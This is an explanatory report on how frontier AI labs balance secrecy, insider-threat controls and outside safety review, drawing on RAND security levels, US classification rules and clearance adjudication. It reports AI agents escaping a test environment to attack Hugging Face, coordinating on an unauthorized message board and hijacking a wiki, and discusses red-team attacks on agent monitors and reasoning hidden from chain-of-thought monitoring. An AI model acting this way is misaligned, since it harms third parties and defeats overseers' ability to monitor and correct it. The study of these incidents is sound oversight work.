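# Outside safety review and insider-threat controls at frontier AI labs

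## Why labs need both secrecy and outside critics

A safety researcher at an AI company might write a document arguing that its newest model is safe enough to use, and want outside experts to look for mistakes in it. The document may also contain information that a rival company or a foreign intelligence service would want, which raises the questions of who may see it and who decides.

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models. They have valuable trade secrets, which are a reason to keep outsiders away. But they also build systems that by their own account could cause severe harm, and a company that judges its own product has a financial stake in the result, so there is also reason to let outsiders in. Outside safety review, in which people a lab does not employ examine its safety claims, models or practices, grew quickly in 2025 and 2026,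 and so did the friction around it. At the start of October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers whom it accused of mishandling sensitive information. Two weeks later Anthropic announced that it had begun giving an outside team close to the access an employee has.

### Weights and algorithmic secrets

The most valuable single object in a lab is the file containing a trained model's weights, the very large set of learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who copies the file has the model. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, estimates that the file for a leading model is probably several terabytes, which makes smuggling it out difficult but possible. Helen Toner leads a Georgetown University centre on technology and security and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023. A thief gets the model without the research team, the months of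 work or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars needed to train it, and can then modify it. RAND, an American research organisation, called weights a developer's "crown jewels" in a 2024 report on protecting them.

Algorithmic secrets are the unpublished methods and know-how that make models better or cheaper to train. They include a model's design, the sequence of its training steps, practical tricks and new research ideas. Such a secret can often be stated in a few sentences, sometimes in one, and Toner notes that researchers carry them from employer to employer in their heads. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) sets out what it would take to protect these secrets, which it calls "algorithmic insights."

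Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months. That is a roughly 2.8-fold reduction per year. On that trend, a company that obtained two years of a leader's methods at once could match the same result with an eighth of the computing power. Most thefts would give a rival far less advantage, because no single trick saves nearly that much and rivals sometimes find the same trick on their own within weeks.

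A thief can use stolen model weights immediately, but needs chips, data and engineers to use a stolen method. A thief who has these can apply the method to every later model, and one who lacks them might still sell it. RAND's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Anyone who had obtained it before publication could have improved every language model they trained from then on.

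Weights and methods also differ in where they are kept. A lab can keep weights on guarded servers and off every laptop, but its methods are spread across code, design documents, chat channels, slides and people's memories. Twenty experts advised RAND on the problem in 2025, and workshop participants said that some of the most important ideas in the field could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. This was a judgement rather than a count of leaks, but the known thefts fit it reasonably well. In 2023 an attacker got into OpenAI's internal communication channels and took information about how the company develops its technology. In January 2026 Linwei Ding became the first person convicted on AI-related charges under the US Economic Espionage Act, for taking large volumes of confidential material, much of it about chips, while working at Google. None of Toner's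 examples of theft involves a frontier model's weights.

### Insiders, and four kinds of conduct

Ding was an insider, but the OpenAI attacker apparently was not. An insider is anyone with authorised access to a lab's systems or information, including staff, contractors and visiting evaluators. INSA, an American association for the intelligence and national security field, traces insider harm to malice, accidents and stolen credentials. With stolen credentials, the insider may have done nothing wrong. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) extends the idea to AI systems that cause harm after an organisation trusts them with access.

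The researcher with the draft doesn't quite fit any of INSA's causes, because they mean well, are paying attention and haven't had their password stolen. It helps to distinguish four kinds of conduct.

Theft means taking protected material on purpose, for money, a new employer or a government. Careless handling discloses it unintentionally, as when an engineer says too much while answering questions after a conference talk. RAND's workshop participants ranked human sources as the top threat and saw such slips as a major risk that technical controls alone cannot address.

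An employee who shares information without authorisation but in good faith does so deliberately, believing that the disclosure will make the technology safer, and may have removed the sensitive parts first. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026 say one of them did this, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI says the three broke clear policies, and the two sides still dispute whether there was any misconduct.

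A protected disclosure is a report that the law shields from retaliation because of what it contains and who receives it. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of the legal policy group LawAI, who reads the law for California employees as covering disclosures to government, to law enforcement or inside the company, but not to private third parties or the press. On that reading, an employee who sends a worrying memo to a state agency may be protected, but would not be for sending it to a safety nonprofit. Even reports to an agency have limited protection, because existing whistleblower laws focus on outright illegality, Toner points out, and much of what alarms safety researchers is legal.

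A secret method that reaches a competitor through a well-meant email is as lost as a stolen one, but the lab's response should still depend heavily on motive. A lab that treats all four kinds of conduct as theft will scare the staff most likely to notice a danger.

### What outside reviewers find

In July 2026, AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, broke out of a test environment at OpenAI and attacked Hugging Face, a company whose site hosts AI models. OpenAI let three outsiders investigate: two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and one from Redwood Research, another safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) drew on six days of work at OpenAI's premises. Earlier accounts described an attack by one or two agents. The outside review put the number at roughly 700,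 according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), and found about 1,200 agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board.

OpenAI also deserves some credit for the fuller picture. It let the outsiders work from its records, and it published its own 37-page report on the same day as their 91-page one (Fortune, 2026).

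An outside reviewer can also agree with a lab's conclusion but find the lab's evidence for it inadequate. Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) examined the argument using unpublished material. Part of the evidence was an internal survey of how staff used the models, which METR thought showed little because of the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", and had overlooked the possibility that AI might speed up AI research substantially well before automating it. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, but it agreed that the risk was very low because of other evidence, including its own tests.

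Reviewers who are involved early can change a document before it is published. When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it read drafts with and without redactions and asked for more evidence. Both Anthropic's report and METR's review went through several revisions as a result. Hands-on testing reveals other problems. In two exercises that METR lists for March and October 2026, outside researchers spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic, and then OpenAI, use to monitor their AI agents. They found new vulnerabilities in both exercises.

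Most of this evidence is METR's account of its own work, and an evaluator has reasons to advertise what it finds. Still, the claim that a survey answer was miscounted is specific, and Anthropic was well placed to contradict it.

### How ideas leave a lab

Publication reaches the most critics but cannot be undone. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive.

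Most research improves through informal feedback. Someone sends a draft to a few people who know the subject, and they write back. This is quick and takes little effort, but often there is no contract and no clear record of what was shared, so hard cases tend to start here. The parties to the OpenAI dispute all endorse the practice in principle. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the dismissed researchers urged the company to support open dialogue between its own safety staff and outside ones, and that a research leader at OpenAI wrote in a memo that the company "strongly" agreed with their recommendations.

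Contracted evaluators see more, but on the lab's terms. Toner describes an auditor who works in the company's facilities under a non-disclosure agreement, so that sensitive information stays largely within the company. An embedded evaluator works inside the lab for a period with access to internal systems and staff. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes embedded evaluators observing a model during training and speaking directly to employees. Each additional evaluator is also another potential source of leaks. METR (2026) sorts sensitive information into six confidentiality levels to limit who knows what. In August 2026 it disclosed that it had had two security incidents, neither of which it believes gave attackers any sensitive information.

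Regulators can receive material that would be dangerous to publish. Toner favors sending the US government the results of tests on cyber operations and on biological and nuclear weapons. Governments can also demand information that a lab has not offered. In the week of the 2026 dismissals, California's attorney general issued an investigative subpoena to OpenAI over cybersecurity incidents and risks. Labs have the least control over disclosure through the press. In July 2024, The New York Times revealed the previous year's theft from OpenAI's internal channels. People also change jobs, and checks on documents can't stop them from taking what they know.

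### Two errors

A lab can do harm by releasing information, such as a training method that lets a competitor catch up or a test result that helps an attacker, or by withholding information that would have exposed a danger. If Anthropic had not shared its survey, for example, METR could not have found the miscounted answer.

Wrongly withholding a document is harder to detect than leaking one. A leak leaves a document, a recipient and often somebody to blame. When a lab withholds a document, outsiders can't write the criticism it would have prompted, so the people who made the decision may never learn that they were wrong. In another of OpenAI's incidents, its agents hijacked a German wiki. Nolan writes that the company reportedly knew for months and disclosed nothing until independent researchers revealed it. Without those researchers, the case would be missing from any count of withheld warnings,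 and we don't know how many others are missing now.

Leaks can also go unnoticed, so the difference is one of degree. Some methods leave no trace that an outsider could detect in a finished model, so a lab may never find out why a rival caught up.

Toner argues that protecting a lab's secrets rarely conflicts with telling outsiders what they need to know. Her list of what outsiders most need covers test results, the goals a lab trains its models to pursue, its reasons for thinking its precautions are sufficient, data on how much of the lab's own research AI already does, and whistleblower reports. Little of this overlaps with the weights, model designs or training recipes that labs need to protect. She adds that spies can already attack the companies that hold commercial secrets, so a fair assessment of any disclosure should use that existing risk as its baseline.

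Safety evidence and trade secrets probably overlap little on most questions, but a great deal on how labs use AI to build AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic let METR share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. By contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) studied the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might go rogue, and the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions that METR marked in the text. For the Anthropic assessment, METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them,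 so readers know that something is missing.

### Timeline, April 2024 to December 2026

- April 2024: OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over an alleged leak, as The Information reported.
- May 2024: RAND published its report on securing model weights.
- July 2024: The New York Times reported the 2023 theft from OpenAI's internal channels.
- October 2025: METR published its review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage report.
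- January 2026: Linwei Ding's trial ended in a conviction for economic espionage.
- May 2026: METR found Anthropic's evidence on automated research inadequate but agreed with its conclusion.
- July 2026: OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.
- 20 July 2026: Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published RAND's report on algorithmic insights.
- 26 August 2026: OpenAI and the METR and Redwood reviewers published separate reports on the attack.
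- 12 September 2026: OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company would follow Anthropic in expanding outside evaluators' access.
- 18 September 2026: Anthropic announced its partnership with the consultancy Accenture on embedded evaluation.
- About 1 October 2026: OpenAI dismissed Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni.
- 15 October 2026: Anthropic announced that METR staff had begun to receive employee-like access.
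- 22 October 2026: METR published the results of the three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring.
- 5 November 2026: METR published its heavily redacted assessment of AI-driven research at Anthropic.

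## Deciding which information to protect

Before a lab can write rules about who may share what, someone has to decide which information needs protecting. RAND's two reports on AI security explain in detail how to protect information but don't settle which information to protect. The US government has been making that decision for decades and has long classified too much.

### What counts as an algorithmic insight

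Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define algorithmic insights as new techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve an AI system's efficiency, performance or ease of deployment. Some apply before or during training, such as a new internal design for the model or a better way to clean data at scale. Others improve a base model after its main training, or make a finished model run faster and answer better. The definition excludes weights, raw datasets and anything already public, unless a company has built the public idea into a proprietary implementation. It still covers much of what a lab's technical staff routinely write down.

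How easily an insight leaks depends on four properties. The first is its length, since one person can memorise a few lines of pseudocode but not a training pipeline of tens of thousands of lines. The second is how many people need it for their jobs, since each of them could leak it. The third is where the lab keeps it, and the fourth is whether outsiders can infer it from the way the product behaves. An insight's value to a thief depends on how well it transfers to other models and how long it stays useful, which can be anything from weeks to years.

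A lab can use some of these six properties to decide what to protect. It gains little by guarding what customers can already see or what rivals will probably discover soon. But RAND's team found no strong link between an insight's value and how hard it is to steal, so a lab can't assume that its best ideas will be hard to steal. None of the six properties concerns what an outside critic would need to see.

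Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that they "take no normative stance" on which insights labs should share or secure. They say the answer depends on factors outside their study, including the harm an insight could enable, the chance that someone else finds it and the overall pace of AI development. That is a reasonable limit for a security study, but a lab that adopts RAND's levels of protection still has to decide for itself which information to protect.

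### Five levels of protection

RAND's 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, defined five security levels for weights, each named for the strongest attacker it should stop. The 2026 report keeps the five attackers and adds measures to protect insights. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker | Examples of measures added for insights | Cost to daily work |
|---|---|---|---|
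| 1 | An amateur with several days and up to $1,000 | Intrusion detection; private copies of AI models for internal testing | Minimal |
| 2 | A professional hacker with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Encrypted devices; sharing by need to know; exit procedures; whistleblower protection | Low |
| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or an insider | Formal sensitivity labels; separate compartments; no personal devices for research; screening of new hires | Noticeable |
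| 4 | A state-backed team of 100 with a year and up to $10 million | Networks with no outside connection; two-person access; reviews of publications; travel rules | Likely to reshape how the organisation works |
| 5 | A leading state's top-priority operation, with 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion | Cleared staff; no remote work; living quarters on site; nobody working across top compartments | Security takes priority over convenience, even when systems are down |

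A compartment is a body of information that only people on a list may see. RAND treats compartments as the main defence for insights. An organisation may protect its two kinds of secret at different levels, such as level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights.

The report measures the burden of security by how much it hinders work rather than by money. Its experts largely agreed about the first two levels and disagreed about the more burdensome ones. Those with intelligence backgrounds mostly thought soundproof rooms and shielding against electronic eavesdropping were essential against foreign states, while some from conventional cybersecurity doubted that these measures were worth the burden. Both groups accepted that the threat was real and that strong security would hinder work. They disagreed about how much the secrets are worth, so better decisions about which information needs protection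 would settle more of the disagreement than better security measures would.

Compartments can also hinder safety work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas, and people checking a safety argument need to do the same. A reviewer who is allowed to see how a lab monitors its model, but not how the lab trained it, can't tell whether training taught the model to evade the monitor. Some preparations also take years, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that parts of levels 4 and 5 could need government support.

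Labs don't publish their position on this scale. Lisa Thiergart co-leads a cross-industry group of about 40 people trying to make level 5 available to US labs. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, gave a personal estimate that most frontier labs were finishing level 2 and moving towards level 3, with a few starting on level 4 and some well behind. That was in May 2025, and labs may have moved since. In July 2026, RAND's team thought it likely that many developers already had the measures for levels 1 and 2. Neither estimate is an audit, but if both are roughly right, many labs have been approaching the level at which RAND first calls for formal sensitivity labels, and will need criteria for applying them.

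### What labs can take from government classification

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in December 2009, sets out rules for classifying US national security information. An official may mark information Confidential if its release could damage national security, Secret if the damage would be serious and Top Secret if it would be exceptionally grave. The official must be able to identify or describe that damage, and should leave the information unclassified if there is significant doubt about the need to protect it. The same test would work in a lab. An employee who wanted to restrict information would have to name a harm that a colleague can dispute, such as "A competitor could copy our data-cleaning method within a month", instead of just saying "This is sensitive".

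Only a limited number of officials have the authority to classify something for the first time. They record many of their decisions in classification guides, which give the level, reason and duration of classification for each item in a subject. Most people who mark documents apply these guides rather than making the judgement themselves. In a lab's guide, one entry might read "scores on safety tests: free to share after release", and another "instructions given to the monitoring system: only under contract". An employee could then check the guide before sending a draft to a friend, and the lab would find it harder to invent a rule afterwards.

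Officials mark individual paragraphs as well as whole documents, starting each paragraph with a label such as (U) for unclassified or (S) for secret. If only two paragraphs of a twenty-page report are secret, its author can extract the rest and circulate it more widely. Marking paragraphs would be especially useful for safety memos, because the evidence critics need is often next to training details they don't need.

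The official must also set a date or an event after which the information becomes public. If no earlier date is suitable, the default is ten years, which the official can extend to 25 for sensitive material. Most historically valuable records are declassified automatically at 25 years unless an exemption applies. Ten years is far too long for AI, given the shelf lives that RAND describes. A lab would do better with limits of months, or with events such as the release of a model or the repair of a vulnerability.

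The order forbids officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or mistakes, or to prevent embarrassment. It also directs people with access to classified information to challenge markings they believe are wrong. These rules matter most to safety critics, because a document showing that a lab ignored a warning is embarrassing even if it contains no trade secrets.

The rules haven't prevented overclassification. At a congressional hearing in 2004, Carol Haave, a senior Pentagon official for counterintelligence and security, estimated that about half of classification decisions were excessive. William Leonard, who ran the Information Security Oversight Office, which oversees the classification system, thought the share might be even higher. Thomas Kean, who chaired the 9/11 Commission, said that three quarters of the classified material he had read should not have been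 classified. These are impressions from experience rather than measurements from a random sample, but two of the three people were responsible for the system they were criticising.

According to the oversight office, agencies reported about 73,000 original classification decisions in 2012 and about 95 million derivative ones, in which somebody carried an existing marking into a new document or email. The ratio of roughly 1,300 derivative decisions to each original one is only approximate, because agencies did not all count in the same way, but one overcautious entry in a guide can clearly spread to a great many documents. Officials also have an incentive to overclassify, since letting a secret out can end a career, while marking a harmless page Secret rarely has any consequence. A lab that adopts the markings should also adopt the right to challenge them, and have someone regularly check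 a sample of restricted documents for material that should not be restricted.

### Open unless classified

President Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), on research, in September 1985, when officials were worried that the Soviet Union was benefiting from American science. In 1982, a National Academy of Sciences panel led by the physicist Dale Corson found that open scientific communication accounted for only a small part of the problem. It recommended tight controls on a few narrow areas rather than loose controls on many.

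The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. The results of such research are to remain unrestricted as far as possible. If national security requires control, the government must classify the research, and it may not otherwise restrict federally funded fundamental research unless a statute provides for it. Agencies are supposed to decide whether classification is appropriate before they award a grant, so researchers shouldn't finish an unclassified project and then learn that an official considers the results too sensitive to discuss.

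None of this binds a frontier lab, because the directive applies to government and expressly distinguishes fundamental research from proprietary research, and most of what labs do is proprietary. A lab could still adopt the default by declaring its tests for dangerous behaviour, and its arguments about what the results mean, open unless someone with authority restricts a project at the start and names the harm that disclosure would cause.

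Safety research sometimes produces commercially valuable methods. Safety researchers helped develop and publish reinforcement learning from human feedback, which RAND gives as an example of a secret worth stealing. A lab that shared everything its safety team wrote would eventually give away something similar. Whether a document is protected by default should therefore depend on what it contains, not on which team wrote it.

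### When the safety concern is itself a secret

Deciding what to protect is hardest when outsiders can't understand a danger without learning something about a secret method. OpenAI faced this problem in September 2026, shortly before it released GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* (2026) broke the news of a technique that improved the model's performance but would make it reveal less of its reasoning.

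A language model can do only so much computation in one step. To solve a hard problem, it writes an intermediate result in a scratchpad and reads that back as input for the next step, as Hashim (2026) explains in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*. The written steps make up its chain of thought, which people and other AI systems can read to check what the model is doing. With the technique in Astra, called recurrent depth or looped transformers, a model passes information through some of its internal layers several times before it writes anything, so more of the reasoning can happen without producing readable text. Kahn (2026) reports in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* that the method can also save a good deal of computing power.

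Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outsiders who had investigated the Hugging Face attack, said the news, if true, might be the worst development for AI safety so far. Another critic, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, pointed out to Kahn that investigators had relied on chains of thought to reconstruct that attack. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company cared deeply about monitoring these chains and would share more details of the design later. He and colleagues said OpenAI had limited its use of the technique so that Astra's reasoning stayed legible. The three researchers OpenAI later dismissed deny leaking the concern.

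OpenAI could have told outsiders that a design change might make Astra's reasoning harder to read, without naming the change. That would have been enough to prompt questions and tests, but critics could not have judged how much further the technique might go in later models. Naming recurrent depth lets them judge this, but it also lets rivals know that a leading lab has found the technique worth using. That knowledge may be more valuable to rivals than the idea itself, since academics had been publishing work on looped transformers for years. Rivals would gain most from the details of how OpenAI made the technique work at scale. Safety reviewers need those details least, because they can measure the technique's effect by testing the model.

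Several experts told Kahn that they were less worried about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. Confirming that the method works would encourage copying, which complicates the case for openness. But secrecy would not have stopped labs from finding the method independently, and would have prevented anyone from arguing for an industry limit. On balance, this favours telling regulators and contracted evaluators early, even if the public hears later.

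OpenAI published a good deal within weeks. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), released with the model on 3 September, devotes more than 25 pages to how well people can monitor the model and includes an outside evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In a letter to OpenAI on 9 September, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) said the company had described Astra as "less monitorable" and asked what it had done to assess whether recurrent depth would affect oversight. The letter cites a post on X by Tomek Korbak, one of the researchers OpenAI dismissed a few weeks later.

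Korbak is also an author of *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026), an OpenAI study that appeared after the dismissals. Pachocki and colleagues report that a model gets better at reasoning without a written chain of thought with some changes to its architecture and with lower perplexity, which means it predicts text better. They expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more intelligent. OpenAI was therefore able to publish the general concern without revealing the design of its models, although the earlier leak had presumably made that decision easier.

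### A private record made public

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI released its internal record of how well its base models predict text. For a text of $N$ tokens, which are words or pieces of words, the log-perplexity is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\ldots,x_{i-1})$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Training a base model consists largely of reducing this number, also called the pretraining loss. Perplexity itself is $e^L$, with natural logarithms. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

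In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) acknowledges that publishing the figures gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but judges that the urgency of shared safety measures across the industry outweighs this harm. He wants developers to use perplexity as a common measure when they agree on standards or limits.

Outsiders analyzed the figures within days. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, used figures for 13 models dating back to GPT-3.5, all measured on the same set of OpenAI's own code. It found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times as fast. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) called the release "rare transparency" from a closed lab.

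Mowshowitz (2026) describes the measure's limits in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. The measure leaves out everything a lab does after pretraining. Scores are also hard to compare across labs, which divide text into tokens differently and train on different data. OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve could be a measurement artefact, but Mowshowitz doubts this. He wants Anthropic, Google and others to publish their own figures, even if outsiders can at first compare only models from the same lab.

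The record is not an algorithmic insight by RAND's definition, since nobody can build a better model from a list of scores. But rivals can learn from it that something began to work much better in early 2026, and it includes an internal model that OpenAI had not released. A more cautious lab could have left that model out and still shown the acceleration, because Cotra, Denain and Cunningham didn't use it in their calculation.

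Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz quotes, suspects that the unredacted version of METR's assessment of Anthropic contains equivalent figures, but has no private knowledge of this. If Calvin is right, two leading labs made opposite decisions about the same kind of number in the same month. Competent people can evidently disagree about what is commercially sensitive, so a label that cites commercial sensitivity should come with an early review date.

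### Sorting ten lines of a safety memo

Suppose a researcher at a lab has written a memo arguing that a new coding model is safe for staff to use. The lab labels information "free to share" if anyone may see it, "under contract" if outsiders must first sign a confidentiality agreement, and "stays inside" if only staff who need it may see it. For each line of the memo, the researcher asks what harm its release would cause, whether a critic needs it to test the argument, and when the harm would end.

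| Line of the memo | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. "Our monitor will catch most attempts by the model to sabotage code." | Free to share | This is the claim that critics have to test, and it reveals no method. |
| 2. "In 400 staged attempts, the monitor caught 371." | Free to share | A critic needs the failure rate. An attacker learns that about one attempt in fourteen succeeds, but not how. |
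| 3. "All 29 missed attempts split the harmful change across several files." | Under contract | An evaluator needs this to look for similar gaps, but an attacker could use it. It becomes free once the lab has fixed the gap. |
| 4. "The monitor works from the following instructions." | Under contract | An evaluator can attack the monitor much more effectively with the text, and so can anyone else. |
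| 5. "The model reuses some of its layers, so it reasons more between written words." | Under contract | The monitor reads written reasoning, so the claim in line 1 depends on this. Rivals would learn which design the lab chose. |
| 6. "Layers 20 to 44 run four times, and this training schedule keeps them stable." | Keep inside | A rival could copy this from a single message. A critic can test its effects without it. |
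| 7. "Without written reasoning the model solves 38% of our test problems, up from 21% for the last model." | Under contract until release, then free | It shows how serious the concern in line 5 is. Before release it also reveals the strength of an unannounced product. |
| 8. "Training took 60,000 chips and eleven weeks." | Keep inside | Rivals could estimate the lab's costs and plans, and the safety argument doesn't rely on it. |
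| 9. "Two engineers asked for a delay, and the head of safety overruled them." | Free to share, without names | It may embarrass the lab, but that isn't a valid reason to withhold it. Removing the names protects the engineers. |
| 10. "The weights are on this server, and these three people can open it." | Keep inside | It would help a thief and has no bearing on whether the monitor works. |

Some of these decisions are debatable. A manager might say that publishing line 9 would make engineers less candid next time, a real harm distinct from embarrassment. The lab could then put the line under contract, as long as it gives candour as the reason on the label.

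Line 5 is a small example of the Astra problem. The researcher can write a second version for the public: "A design change lets the model do more reasoning without writing it down." Someone who reads that sentence and the figures in line 7 will know what to worry about, but not which design is responsible.

A rival might still guess the design from the two together. Executive Order 13526 allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified facts if the combination reveals something that the separate facts do not. A lab needs a similar check on the finished memo before clearing it, but should use that check sparingly, because almost any two facts about a model would help a rival a little. The public sentence in this memo should stay, because without it outsiders would have no reason to ask whether a monitor that depends on written reasoning still works.

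## Deciding whom to trust: lessons from security clearances

The labels on that memo only help if the lab knows whom it can trust with the lines marked "keep inside". RAND's scale calls for screening new hires at level 3 and for cleared staff at level 5, but somebody still has to decide what a background check's findings mean. Roughly four million people hold US government security clearances. The government decides whether to trust a person with classified information through a procedure called clearance adjudication.

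### From application to decision

An agency or a contractor has to sponsor each applicant for a security clearance, for a job that needs one, and with rare exceptions the applicant has to be a US citizen. Applicants fill in Standard Form 86, a long questionnaire about relatives, foreign contacts, travel, past jobs, debts, drug use and arrests. OPM, the government's personnel office, says on the form that answering is voluntary, but that investigators can't finish without the answers and that a false answer can lead to dismissal or prosecution. Investigators, most of whom work for the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), then check police, credit and employment records. For a top secret clearance, they also interview the applicant and people who know them.

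The file then goes to an adjudicator. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, sets out thirteen guidelines for this decision in *Security Executive Agent Directive 4* (2017), known as SEAD 4. Adjudicators across the government have used them since June 2017. The guidelines cover allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, crime, handling of protected information, outside activities and use of information technology.

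ODNI does not appear to have revised the SEAD 4 guidelines. The official list of directives, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Security Executive Agent*, records a 2020 revision of the polygraph rules but no revision of SEAD 4, and Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* still recommended the guidelines to AI labs in July 2026.

Each guideline describes a concern and lists facts that could raise it and mitigating conditions that could ease it. For example, unpaid debts count against an applicant, but they count less if a divorce or medical emergency caused them and the applicant is keeping to a repayment plan.

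Under the whole-person standard, the adjudicator considers favourable and unfavourable information together instead of adding up points. Nine factors guide the decision, including how serious and recent the conduct was, the person's age and motive at the time, whether anyone could use it to put pressure on them, and whether it is likely to happen again. The adjudicator may approve an applicant only if doing so is clearly consistent with national security, and "any doubt shall be resolved in favor of the national security." Because the adjudicator is predicting a risk rather than punishing an offence, an applicant can fail without having done anything wrong.

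An adjudicator can also approve someone with a warning, or on condition that they accept extra monitoring, restricted access or regular checks on their finances.

### Reasons, replies and hearings

An applicant's rights after an unfavourable decision depend on their employer. Defence contractors' staff have stronger rights, under the Department of Defense's *Defense Industrial Personnel Security Clearance Review Program* (1992). Federal employees have at least the rights in President Clinton's Executive Order 12968 (1995), and some agencies give them more.

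| Step | Employee of a defence contractor | Federal employee (minimum) |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | A statement of reasons that lists the allegations | A written explanation, as detailed as national security permits |
| Reply | A sworn answer within 20 days that admits or denies each allegation | A written reply, after a chance to request the documents behind the decision |
| Hearing | A hearing before an administrative judge, with witnesses and cross-examination | An appearance in person before an official who did not investigate the case |
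| Appeal | A three-member board that looks for errors and takes no new evidence | A written appeal to a panel of at least three, two of them from outside the security field |

At a clearance hearing for a contractor's employee, a government lawyer has to produce evidence for any allegation the employee disputes. The employee then has to persuade the judge that granting the clearance is safe.

Contractors have these rights because of William Greene, an engineer who lost his clearance and then his job in the 1950s over statements by people he never had a chance to question. In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), the Supreme Court held that neither Congress nor the president had authorised such a procedure. President Eisenhower created the contractors' hearings by executive order the following year.

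The Court was much less willing to help in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan worked as a labourer at a base for nuclear submarines. The Navy denied him a clearance because of a past drinking problem and criminal convictions, some of which he hadn't disclosed, and then removed him from his job. He went to the Merit Systems Protection Board, an independent body that hears federal employees' appeals. By five votes to three, the Court held that the board could not review the reasons for denying the clearance. It could check only whether the job required one, whether the Navy had denied it and followed the proper procedure, and whether Egan could have moved to another job. The majority reasoned that outsiders lack the expertise to second-guess a prediction about security, and that nobody has a right to a clearance. Courts can still hear some constitutional claims, but otherwise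 an agency that follows its procedures makes the final decision on the merits.

### Foreign relatives, handling errors and outside work

Three of the thirteen guidelines are most relevant to AI labs. Under the one on foreign influence, adjudicators consider whether relatives, friends or property abroad could divide someone's loyalties or expose them to pressure. ODNI forbids discrimination based on national origin, and a second citizenship is not disqualifying by itself. But adjudicators consider which country a relative lives in and whether that country is known to target Americans to obtain secrets, so two people who are equally close to their relatives abroad can get different decisions.

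The guideline on protected information covers companies' proprietary information as well as government secrets. It applies to both deliberate and negligent disclosures, including those made to people at seminars and conferences. Leaking a lab's proprietary information could therefore count against a researcher who later applies for a clearance.

Under the guideline on outside activities, an adjudicator may be concerned about paid or volunteer work for any organisation that analyses, discusses or publishes material on protected technology. At an AI lab, the same guideline would cover work for METR, most university AI departments and many workshops. The concern is resolved if a security office reviews the activity and finds no conflict. This suggests that labs should ask safety researchers to disclose their outside work, and stop it only when someone can identify a specific conflict.

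The case of Wen, an invented engineer, shows how an adjudicator would weigh these factors together. A defence contractor wants a top secret clearance for her. She moved from China to the United States at 22, became a citizen twelve years ago, and has a husband, two children and a house in Ohio. Her parents are retired teachers in Chengdu, and she calls them every week. Her brother works for a state-owned telecoms company. Three years ago she sent slides to a conference organiser without noticing that one showed a customer's unreleased design. She told her manager the same evening, the organiser deleted the file, and she took a training course.

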